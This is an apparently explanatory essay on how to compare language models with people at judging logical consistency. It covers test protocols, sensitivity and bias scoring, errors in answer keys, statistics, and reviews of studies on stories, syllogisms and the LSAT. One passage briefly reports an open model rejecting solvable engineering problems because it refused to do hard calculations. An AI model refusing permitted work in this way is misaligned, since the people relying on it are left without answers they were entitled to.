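Whether participants may use AI depends on the research question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. This suits a study of how people and AI work together, but the scores can't serve as a baseline for people alone.

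A human score can mislead when later writers quote it without the test conditions. On questions from V\*, a test about small details in large images, Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 61% right, while the published human score is 99%. The two tests differed in their questions and answer options, but Kang and colleagues' participants also couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues suggest labelling such a score "display-limited". A human score from a consistency test with a short deadline could also be labelled "time-limited".

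### A protocol for a consistency test

Here is one way to put all this together, for the claim that a particular model judges short sets of English statements better than people. The test would have 240 new sets, 60 of each of these types:

- ordinary sets that most people should get right
- sets built to produce illusions
- sets where any inconsistency appears only when all the statements are taken together
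- sets that use "all", "some" and "none"

Half of the problems of each type would be consistent. A solver would compute the answers, and two logicians would independently check that the English matches the formulas. The instructions would define "consistent" and explain how to read "if", "or else" and "all". Three groups of people would take part, and each group's results would support a different claim.

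| Group | Conditions | Claim if the model wins |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of adults | alone, with paper | it beats typical adults |
| People who have passed a university logic course | alone, with paper | it beats people with logic training |
| Teams of three logic lecturers | discussion, a solver and several days | it beats a strong human procedure |

People in the first two groups would each judge 48 sets, 12 of each type, in a supervised session with a break. They would first do ten practice sets with feedback, and the model would get the same ten sets with their answers in its prompt. All the statements would stay on the screen, and a generous limit of five minutes per set would stop people from getting stuck. Everyone would get an hourly wage and a bonus for each correct verdict. The lecturers would judge all 240 sets, with the same instructions, practice and bonus.

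At the end of the session, each person in the first two groups would see six of the sets they had missed and six they had got right, or fewer if they had missed fewer than six. They would judge each set again and justify their verdict by describing a situation that fits all the statements or explaining the conflict. These second verdicts would not count toward the main score.

The model would judge each set in a new conversation, at its highest reasoning setting. It would have no tools for the comparison with the first two groups, and a solver for the comparison with the lecturers. The researchers would score its first answer, then run it four more times to see how often its verdict changes and report those runs separately. They would count a refusal, an unreadable answer or a skipped set as wrong, for people and the model alike, and report how many there were.

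Before testing anyone except a pilot group, the researchers would publish a dated plan. In it, they would specify the exact model and settings, the size of each group and how they calculated it, the attention checks, and the rule for excluding people. They would also specify the main comparison for each group and what result would count against the claim. For example, they should state in the plan whether it counts as a win if the model beats people on the illusions but loses on the ordinary sets.

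The plan also needs a rule for disputed answers. Two logicians who had not worked on the test would blindly review every set on which the model or most people disagreed with the answer key, plus a random sample of the others. If they changed the key, the researchers would rescore both the model and the people, even if the model lost points.

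## How to score judges and compare them

Overall accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the answer key. It is the obvious score for comparing a model with people who judged the same sets of statements, but it depends on how many of those sets are inconsistent. Suppose a company has 1,000 short documents, 50 of which contradict themselves, and is choosing between two models that Chen and colleagues tested for *LogiConBench*. On sets of five statements, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly judged 78.4% of the consistent sets and 96.6% of the inconsistent ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, correctly judged 95.1% of the consistent sets and 2.4% of the inconsistent ones.

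If both models did as well on the company's documents as they did in testing, GPT-5 would find 48 of the 50 contradictions, raise 205 false alarms, and classify 79% of the documents correctly. Haiku would find only one contradiction but classify 90% of the documents correctly, so a company that went by overall accuracy would choose Haiku.

In *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, a test of reasoning about physical systems, Thomas (2026) makes the same complaint about accuracy on yes-or-no questions and reports the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers have no relation to the truth. On a test with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent sets, the percentages above would give GPT-5 a coefficient of 0.76 and Haiku one of −0.07. The coefficient shows that Haiku's answers have almost no relation to the truth, but it doesn't show whether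 a judge leans towards answering "consistent" or "inconsistent".

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory gives separate numbers for a judge's skill, called sensitivity, and its leaning toward one answer, called response bias. It assumes that every set of statements gives the judge an impression of conflict, and that the judge answers "inconsistent" when the impression is strong enough. Inconsistent sets give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from consistent and inconsistent sets overlap, so the judge will make some mistakes wherever the cut-off lies. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of set, and response bias depends on where the judge puts the cut-off.

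If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, two percentages are enough to calculate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of inconsistent sets that the judge calls inconsistent. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of consistent sets that it calls inconsistent. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

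- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

GPT-5 has a hit rate of 96.6% and a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, so its d′ is 1.83 + 0.79, or about 2.6. A judge who cannot tell consistent sets from inconsistent ones has a d′ of 0. GPT-5's c is about −0.5, and the negative value means it leans toward answering "inconsistent". The table gives results for seven of the fourteen models, assuming that every wrong answer was a readable verdict.

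| Model | Right on consistent sets | Right on inconsistent sets | Overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 96.6% | 87.5% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 74.9% | 96.9% | 85.9% | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 95.3% | 79.5% | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 93.8% | 64.0% | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% | 2.4% | 48.8% | −0.3 | 1.8 |
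| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 14.9% | 31.2% | −1.1 | 0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar overall scores, but Sonnet is clearly better at distinguishing consistent sets from inconsistent ones. Most of its errors are consistent sets that it labels inconsistent. If each model kept its own sensitivity but had no bias toward either answer, Sonnet would score about 71% and GPT-5 about 90%.

A judge's leaning toward one answer isn't always a fault. Someone who checks the safety instructions for a reactor should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one contradiction. But two judges with the same sensitivity can get different accuracy scores just because one is more cautious, so a higher score isn't necessarily evidence of better logic.

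Pooling people's verdicts can understate their skill. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2. One is reluctant to say "inconsistent" and has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the other is quick to say it and has rates of 98% and 50%. If a researcher pools their verdicts, the combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.3. A single model has only one cut-off, so its d′ isn't lowered in this way. The researcher should therefore calculate d′ for each person and then average the results.

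Perfect scores also need an adjustment, because z(100%) is infinite. A common one is to add half a hit and half a miss to the count. Grok 4 Fast got all the inconsistent five-statement sets right when its prompt included worked examples with reasoning. With the adjustment, its d′ is about 3.9 if there were 500 such sets and 4.1 if there were 1,000. Near the top of the scale, d′ therefore depends on the number of items as well as the judge's skill.

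### Scores well below 50%

Someone who tossed a coin for each of 1,000 sets would almost never get less than 45% right, so GPT-4o's 31% needs an explanation. People can score far below 50% on illusions, but psychologists designed those problems to mislead. *LogiConBench* uses random formulas, which should not mislead a model more often than not.

Unreadable answers are one possible cause of GPT-4o's d′ of −1.1. The paper's appendix on metrics counts "yes" as the right answer for a consistent set and "no" for an inconsistent one, and it gives no rule for anything else. Suppose 38% of GPT-4o's answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. If its other answers were unrelated to whether the set was consistent, and it said "yes" about three times as often as "no", it would get the scores in the table. Its true d′ would then be 0.

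The prompt may also have confused some models. The main text describes the task as deciding whether the statements lead to a contradiction, so "yes" would naturally mean "inconsistent", but under the appendix's rule it means "consistent". A model that mixed up the two answers could reason well and still score below 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that understanding the task mattered a great deal. With three worked examples in the prompt, its overall accuracy on five-statement sets rose from 57% to 87%, and its d′ rose from 0.4 to 2.6, slightly above GPT-5's 2.3 with the same prompt. The examples probably showed the model what the question was and how to answer it, since three examples are unlikely to have taught it that much logic.

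GPT-5's apparent bias toward "inconsistent" could also come from errors in the answer key, because labelling sets by following links between pairs of formulas can mark an inconsistent set "consistent". If about a fifth of the "consistent" labels were wrong, a judge that correctly classified 96.6% of both consistent and inconsistent sets would get GPT-5's two scores. Checking the labels with truth tables would show whether GPT-5 has this bias.

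The version of the paper submitted for review has other faults that call for caution. The appendix says that the test had 500 consistent and 500 inconsistent items, but 95.1% of 500 is 475.5, so Haiku's score must be based on a different number of items. A table for harder items lists accuracies as high as 109%. In every row of that table, overall accuracy rises by exactly 0.05 percentage points with each added statement, which is far too regular for real test results.

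### How a faulty key can reverse a ranking

Errors in an answer key can make a worse judge score higher than a perfect one. Suppose 12 of the key's 200 verdicts are wrong. A perfect judge disagrees with the key on those 12 and scores 94%. A logic lecturer who makes the same 12 mistakes as the key, plus four of her own, scores 98%, although only 184 of her verdicts (92%) are right.

If a judge disagrees with the key on a share *d* of yes-or-no items, and the key is wrong on a share *e*, the judge's true error rate lies between |*d* − *e*| and *d* + *e*. The lecturer disagrees with the key on 2% of items and the key is wrong on 6%, so she is wrong on between 4% and 8%. A judge who scores 94% against the same key could be wrong on 0% to 12%. A score above the ceiling, 94% here, is therefore a sign that a judge shares some of the key's mistakes.

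Mistakes in the key distort the comparison less when the judges don't share them. If the lecturer's 8% of errors were independent of the key's, she would score 87%, and the perfect judge would still score higher. But experts often misread the same sentences, and if a model helped to write or screen the items, similar models may share its mistakes.

The perfect judge and the lecturer disagree on only 16 of the 200 sets. On the other 184, both gain a point or neither does, regardless of the answer key. A researcher who wants to know which of two judges is better can therefore recheck just the sets on which they disagree. This does not show how accurate either judge is, because both may be wrong on sets where they agree.

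### When experts' ratings are the key

Some tests use experts' ratings as the answer key, so even a perfect judge cannot expect a perfect score on them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, LMCA, which has 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts about philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and other subjects. The experts rated how good the arguments were, which is a broader question than consistency, but any test that relies on opinions has the same scoring problem.

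One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is poor because the premise only reports what she believes. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which covers an earlier version of the test, three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

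According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate about 50 of the arguments, and used how much these people agreed to estimate that a judge with perfect taste would score about 85.

Each rating reflects both the quality of the argument and some noise, such as the rater's mood or a careless reading. If the noise is independent, a perfect judge's correlation with a single rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters. For example, if two experts correlate at about 0.72, a perfect judge would correlate with either one at about 0.85. A model that scored 0.80 could therefore agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does, and still be worse than a perfect judge.

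The estimate of 85 could be too high. It accounts only for mistakes the raters make independently, but people who work on the same project may well share some views about philosophy. A model could also score above 85 without judging better than the experts. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and most have only one rating, so a model that learned her rating habits would gain points that a perfect judge would not.

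Style may also help a judge score well. In the earlier version, the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Raters weren't told who wrote each critique, but it was often obvious, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by recognising the writer. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges. This probably corrected some mistakes, but any change toward those models' ratings raised their scores.

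In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models still scored well below the ceiling, and they loosely expected models to approach it about a year later.

### Why agreeing with people is not the same as being right

A model can agree with people more than people agree with one another. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had GPT-4o rate the logical quality of advice from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with those of 52 people recruited online. The people followed the same instructions as the model and gave 549 ratings of 299 pieces of advice.

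The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.212 between GPT-4o and a person but only 0.101 between two people. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o judged logic better than people do.

Both figures are low, and noise explains much of the gap. If people's ratings vary a lot at random, two people will rarely agree. A steadier judge will agree with each of them more often, because only one of the two ratings being compared varies much. If kappa is treated as a correlation, a rough calculation suggests that the average rating from about seven of these people would track their shared opinion as well as GPT-4o did. A model can usefully replace seven untrained raters without having superhuman judgement.

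That shared opinion may also be wrong. If people and GPT-4o all preferred advice that was fluent or seemed kind, they would agree more without judging the logic any better. GPT-4o scored advice from one of the specially trained models about half a point lower than the human readers did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it was partly penalising the values in the advice, which it had been told to ignore. Nobody had an independent answer to check either set of scores against.

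### What to do when the key is in doubt

A correct verdict on consistency can come with a proof, unlike a verdict on most matters of opinion. Many solvers can write out a proof of inconsistency that a much simpler program then checks. A test could also let any judge, human or model, challenge the answer key by supplying a proof, so that judges wouldn't lose points for correct answers. Someone would still have to check the translation into formulas.

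For real documents, where a formal proof is often impossible, the best remedy is probably blind adjudication, in which reviewers see the statements and the competing verdicts but not whether each verdict came from the key, the model or a person. Model prose is often recognisable even without names, so writing the reasons in a standard form helps. An assistant can also shuffle the order of the verdicts.

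Reviewers can estimate how many errors a model shares with the answer key by checking a random sample of the items on which the two agree. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 920 of 1,000 items, and reviewers find that it was right on 40 of the 80 disagreements. If they check only the disagreements, its score rises from 92% to 96%. But if they also check 100 randomly chosen agreements and find three wrong, then about 28 of the 920 agreements are probably wrong, and the model's estimated accuracy is 93%.

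A sample of 100 is too small to estimate that figure precisely. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the model's accuracy between 88% and 95%. Reviewing 400 agreements and finding 12 errors would narrow that range to about 91–95%. The larger review is tedious, but a claim that a model beats people by two points depends on that added precision.

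Some statistical methods also work without an answer key. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a well-known one in 1979. In a simplified version, three judges answer yes-or-no items, half of which are consistent. Each judge is equally accurate on consistent and inconsistent items, and the judges' errors are independent. If *a* is a judge's accuracy, let *b* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two judges, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their *b* values.

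Suppose a model agrees with Ann on 86% of items and with Ben on 81.5%, while Ann and Ben agree on 78%. The products of each pair's *b* values are then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The model's *b* squared is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so its *b* is 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation, which needs no answer key, gives accuracies of 90% for Ann and 85% for Ben.

But the method fails when judges share mistakes. If Ann and Ben are right 90% and 85% of the time but often misread the same sentences, they might agree on 88% of items instead of 78%. The calculation would then put Ann at 97% and the model at 89%, which ranks Ann above the model although the model is more accurate. Two similar models on the panel could distort the result in the models' favour. This is a real danger, because *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model's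 failures reliably predicted which questions larger models would find difficult. Including some items with proven answers would show whether the estimates can be trusted.

### Is the difference more than luck?

Even with a perfect answer key, one judge may beat another by luck. When both have judged the same sets, the comparison should use McNemar's test, which counts only the sets that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a model gets 380 of 400 sets right and a person gets 360. If both are right on 350, the model alone is right on 30 and the person alone on 10. If they were equally good, each of those 40 sets would be equally likely to be one that the model got right or one that the person got right, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries.

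With about 430 independent verdicts from the model and as many from people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. If both judge the same sets of statements and tend to get the same ones wrong, about 310 sets may be enough. Telling 95% from 96% takes about 6,700 verdicts from each, so most studies are too small to support claims of a one-point lead.

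Verdicts from the same person are not independent, since some people judge better than others. If nine people each judge 48 sets, and a tenth of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between people, their 432 verdicts carry about as much information about people in general as 76 independent ones. Recruiting more people helps much more than giving the same nine people more sets to judge.

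The items in a study are a sample, as the people are, and a different batch might have suited the model less. Resampling can account for chance in both samples. A program draws people and items at random from the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on who took part and which items they got. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this and found that human ratings of the advice averaged 0.26 points higher than model ratings, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.46.

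### Comparing a model with individuals

A model can beat the human average while scoring below most people. If nine people score 95% and one scores 45%, the average is 90%, so a model that scores 92% is above the average but below nine of the ten people. A better comparison shows where the model's score falls among the individual scores.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared models with people on a different logical task. Both had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from examples. Each meaning was a rule, such as "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". About 22 people had tried each of the 112 rules. Loo and colleagues warn that the human average can be easy for models to beat, because on many rules a few people did very badly and pulled it down.

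Over the last quarter of the examples, GPT-4 averaged 81% and people averaged 84%. Loo and colleagues also compared scores rule by rule, and GPT-4 was in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17.0% of the rules. For comparison, they picked one person at random for each rule and repeated this 10,000 times. Those people were in the bottom quarter on 18.3% of the rules on average, so by this measure GPT-4 did about as well as an ordinary participant.

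Whether GPT-4 or people have the higher average score also depends on the mix of rules. GPT-4 scored 99% on the 34 rules that needed only "and", "or" and "not", and people scored 93%. On the 78 rules that involved comparing objects or words like "every" and "some", GPT-4 scored 74% and people scored 79%.

On other logical questions, *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* found that people's performance did not match the pattern of the models' failures. Researchers should therefore publish every verdict, so that others can see which sets the model got wrong and how many people got them right.

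Comparing people with the best of many models can also mislead, because the top score is partly luck. If fourteen models each have a true accuracy of 90% and each judges 400 sets, the highest score will typically fall between 92% and 93%. That model would appear to beat people who also averaged 90%, but only by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best model on one batch of sets and comparing it with people on another.

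## What direct comparisons of models and people have found

Very few studies have asked people and models to judge the consistency of the same texts. Most of the human data come from related tasks, such as judging whether an argument is valid. Many of the models in these studies are two or more years old.

### Contradictions in short stories

The plot-hole study described earlier comes closest to a direct comparison. For *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) built a test of 414 stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends of about 730 words. Half of them contained a planted contradiction. In one, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, then plod through morning mist under blooming branches. Nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the stories, and each story received three verdicts. The students earned $5 per story, plus a 30% bonus if they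 got more than 70% right.

The students got 76% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, also got 76% right on the full set, but its errors were very different from theirs. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last two columns use the formulas for sensitivity and response bias from the previous section.

| Judge | Planted contradictions flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
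|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64% | 12% | 76% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 76% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| o1, medium effort | 42% | 2% | 70% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

OpenAI's o1 was better than the students at telling the two kinds of story apart, but it was less accurate because it rarely reported a contradiction. Without a bias toward either answer, o1 would have scored about 83%, the students 78% and Claude 77%. The estimate for o1 depends most on the bell-curve assumption because its bias was so strong. Pooling the students' verdicts also understates their sensitivity, and with only 50 stories, their true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. The study therefore doesn't support a confident ranking of the three.

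Judges also had to point to the conflicting sentences. Claude flagged the right passage in 64% of the altered stories, and the students' scores imply that they did so in about 48%. According to Sclar and colleagues, the students' mistakes mostly came from overlooking details, while models tended to read too much into the text. For example, Claude wrongly saw a contradiction when a character promised not to try any suit more than once and then tried several suits.

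Reviewers examined 37 of Claude's apparent false alarms and agreed that eight of the original stories did contradict themselves. The researchers dropped such stories from the final scores.

A second set of 200 stories averaged 2,700 words. The best model, again o1, got only 61% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. No students read these stories, so the low score doesn't show that people would have done better. They might have done just as badly, since details are easier to forget in longer texts.

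### Contradictions in documents and in Wikipedia

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) tested whether language models could detect contradictions within a document, using 449 news reports, stories and Wikipedia articles with a planted contradiction and 442 without. It concluded that GPT-4 "can outperform humans on this task" but was unreliable, particularly when a contradiction depended on nuance or context. Outperforming people here is not hard, since earlier psychological research had found that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar factual texts, especially when the conflicting sentences are far apart. A model may therefore do better just by being more attentive, without being better at logic.

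GPT-4 also wrote the contradictions, so it may have recognised its own style. Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by including some altered documents that two annotators had judged free of contradiction.

Some of the planted contradictions are not strictly contradictions. One category includes "I slam the door" followed by the door opening, but a slammed door can open again. Another has a rescue team searching for a boy "happily" instead of "worriedly". The models did much worse on contradictions about emotions and opinions than on those about facts, and doubtful items like these may explain part of the gap.

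Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested GPT-4o on the same documents and found an accuracy of about 74%. They compared ways of prompting a model, not models with people, and GPT-4o was already old by then.

Finding contradictions between documents is even harder. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title to 1492. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to look for such conflicts (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). It searches Wikipedia for evidence against a given fact and uses a language model to judge what it finds.

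Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a tool called CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study compared editors with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that the tool has better judgement than its users.

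Other results from the study by Semnani and colleagues suggest the opposite. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed only 23 of those as inconsistent. On a separate set of facts with human-checked labels, the best automatic system had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means that, given one inconsistent fact and one consistent fact, it would rank the inconsistent one as more suspect about three times in four. The researchers noticed that people were generally good at confirming a conflict but slower than the model at finding the pages that might contain one.

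### What is known about the models of 2026

A literature search found no sound comparison between the models of 2026 and people on judging consistency, and no study that tested recent models on the classic illusions of consistency. The search was not exhaustive, so such work may exist.

The closest recent evidence comes from tests of models alone. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem had a solution and the other was impossible because the facts it stated could not all be true. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it moving down by 2.84 mm. No single statement is absurd by itself, so a model has to work out what the statements imply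 before it can see the conflict.

The prompt did not warn the models that a problem might be faulty, though they could answer "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, and the older Opus 4.8 rejected only seven. Models that were better at solving ordinary problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones.

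The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also 14 of the solvable ones, because it was refusing to do hard sums rather than spotting contradictions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a related test with both kinds of problem, in which GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and solved all 70 valid ones.

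Some of the apparent failures were reporting errors. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 apparently missed 12 impossible problems between them, but in 11 of the 12 answers the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and then marked the original as "solved". Someone who reads only the final status would conclude that the model had missed the contradiction. A person filling in the same form might do the same thing, so a test that collects only a yes or no may not show whether the person or model noticed the flaw.

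These results show that the best models of late 2026 can reliably catch some contradictions that take real calculation to find, but without human scores they can't show that the models are superhuman. Most people couldn't attempt these problems, so the interesting comparison would be with practising engineers.

### When the subject matter interferes with the logic

There is much more human data on deduction. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and models three kinds of logic problem in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, first released in 2022 and later extended to newer models. The models included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. A content effect is a change in how well someone reasons when the subject matter changes but the logic stays the same.

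In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then …" by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Both were usually right, and the believability of the right answer made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Syllogisms were harder. People often accept this one, adapted from Lampinen and colleagues:

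- Every student reads.
- Some readers write essays.
- So some students write essays.

The argument that some students write essays is invalid because the readers who write essays may not be students, so the premises are consistent with no student writing an essay. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that "some students are professors". In the experiment, both people and models were more accurate when the believable answer was correct. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments because they found the conclusions believable.

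The third task was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Many people choose D and 3, but turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on the back.

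Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall, although those who took longer were more accurate. The models generally did better than people, and realistic rules, such as one about who may drink alcohol, improved the models' accuracy more than people's.

Models had overtaken ordinary participants on one classic test of logic by about 2023. This is superhuman only in a weak sense, because the participants scored close to chance. An earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite found that even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract versions right. The puzzle is also in many textbooks, so its solution probably appears many times in the models' training data, even though the researchers wrote new rules for the cards.

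Comparing models with people on valid syllogisms alone can make the models look better than they are. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) compared open models with earlier data in which people were right on 44.6% of valid syllogisms and 41.0% of invalid ones. These scores are better than they sound, because there were nine possible conclusions to choose from. Meta's LLaMA models equalled or beat people on the valid syllogisms but couldn't recognise the invalid ones.

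Reasoning models have since done far better on syllogisms. In Zang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got a perfect score when graded by modern logic, on syllogisms about both real and nonexistent things. But subject matter can still affect a recent model's verdicts. In the same test, how closely Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed modern logic depended on whether the subject existed.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists content effects among the weaknesses of language models. Its evidence is the study by Lampinen and colleagues, so the survey doesn't show that current reasoning models have the problem to a similar degree.

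### Whether stronger models make more human mistakes

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues at Oxford found some evidence that language models don't have a large advantage over people on logical illusions. Models should have one if they avoid the mistakes that people make. The study started from a theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and, when new information arrives, keep only those that seem to match it. This is quick, but according to the theory it leads to bad reasoning because people sometimes drop a possibility too early.

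In one of their examples, slightly shortened here, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people in an earlier study said yes. The king reminded them of the first possibility, so they forgot the second. The conclusion doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack.

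The researchers used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicted a fallacy. They gave the problems to 38 models, the newest from early 2025, and asked what followed, if anything. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. They measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

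Higher-rated models were no more likely to be right, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicted. The correlation between a model's rating and that share was 0.36, so rating accounts for only about an eighth of the variation. The proportion of all answers that contained a predicted fallacy showed no significant trend with rating.

The order of the premises also affected the models' answers, as it often affects people's, even though it makes no logical difference. When the researchers reversed the order, GPT-4.5 answered correctly on 68% of the problems where it had committed a fallacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 65%.

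The results may not apply to current models. Reasoning models had at most 2,400 tokens, or roughly 1,800 words, to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, was excluded because the scoring program couldn't read more than a fifth of its answers. The scoring was also lenient, since any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, even one that just repeated a premise.

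A bigger limitation is that no people attempted the 383 problems. An answer counts as "human-like" if it matches the theory's prediction, but people might not make all the errors the theory predicts. A different study of logical questions, mentioned in the last section, also found that people's performance did not follow the pattern of the models' failures.

If the trend is real, human error is an awkward standard for judging models. A strong model could beat the human average on ordinary items but make the same errors as people on illusions, so a test full of illusions would understate its general ability. In practice, shared errors are more dangerous than independent ones, because a human reviewer who finds the same wrong answer natural will approve it. A study could measure shared errors by giving models and people the same items and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer.

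### A perfect score on the law school test

Unlike most experiments, examinations provide scores from a large number of people who badly wanted to do well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on the April 2025 Law School Admission Test, which came out after all the models' training data. The test has 77 questions, 50 on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. In one logical reasoning question, an argument treats playing cards as paper currency, which works only if the cards were made of paper. Finding such an assumption is close to judging consistency, because it means noticing that the premises could be true while the conclusion is false.

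Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly with a minimal prompt. It scored 98.7% and 96.1% with two other prompts. DeepSeek-R1 got a perfect score with those two prompts and missed one question with the minimal one. GPT-5 missed one question with each prompt, which still converts to 180, the highest possible score.

The perfect scores are less informative than the models' general level of accuracy. Six larger models each took the test with three prompts, and three of those 18 runs were perfect. A model with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly will get all 77 right about one time in five. On 1,037 older questions, the five best models scored between 97.2% and 98.8%, although some of those questions may have been in their training data.

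Ku also had each model answer every question five times, and describes the best models' errors as deterministic, meaning that a model usually gives the same wrong answer every time. The results only partly support this. On the April 2025 test, the five best models got 12 first answers wrong, and a majority vote of the five attempts corrected only three. On the older questions, it corrected 68 of about 142. So roughly half of those errors were slips, and the rest look more systematic.

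Ku compares these scores with people's using published figures. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3.5 scored 149, better than about 40% of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88%. The median among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. Law school applicants are a much stronger baseline than online volunteers, since they are well educated and many spend months preparing.

Applicants take the test under a time limit, while the models answered one question at a time with no time limit. Percentiles therefore compare the models with people who were rushed. Many applicants would score higher if they had a whole day, but nobody knows by how much.

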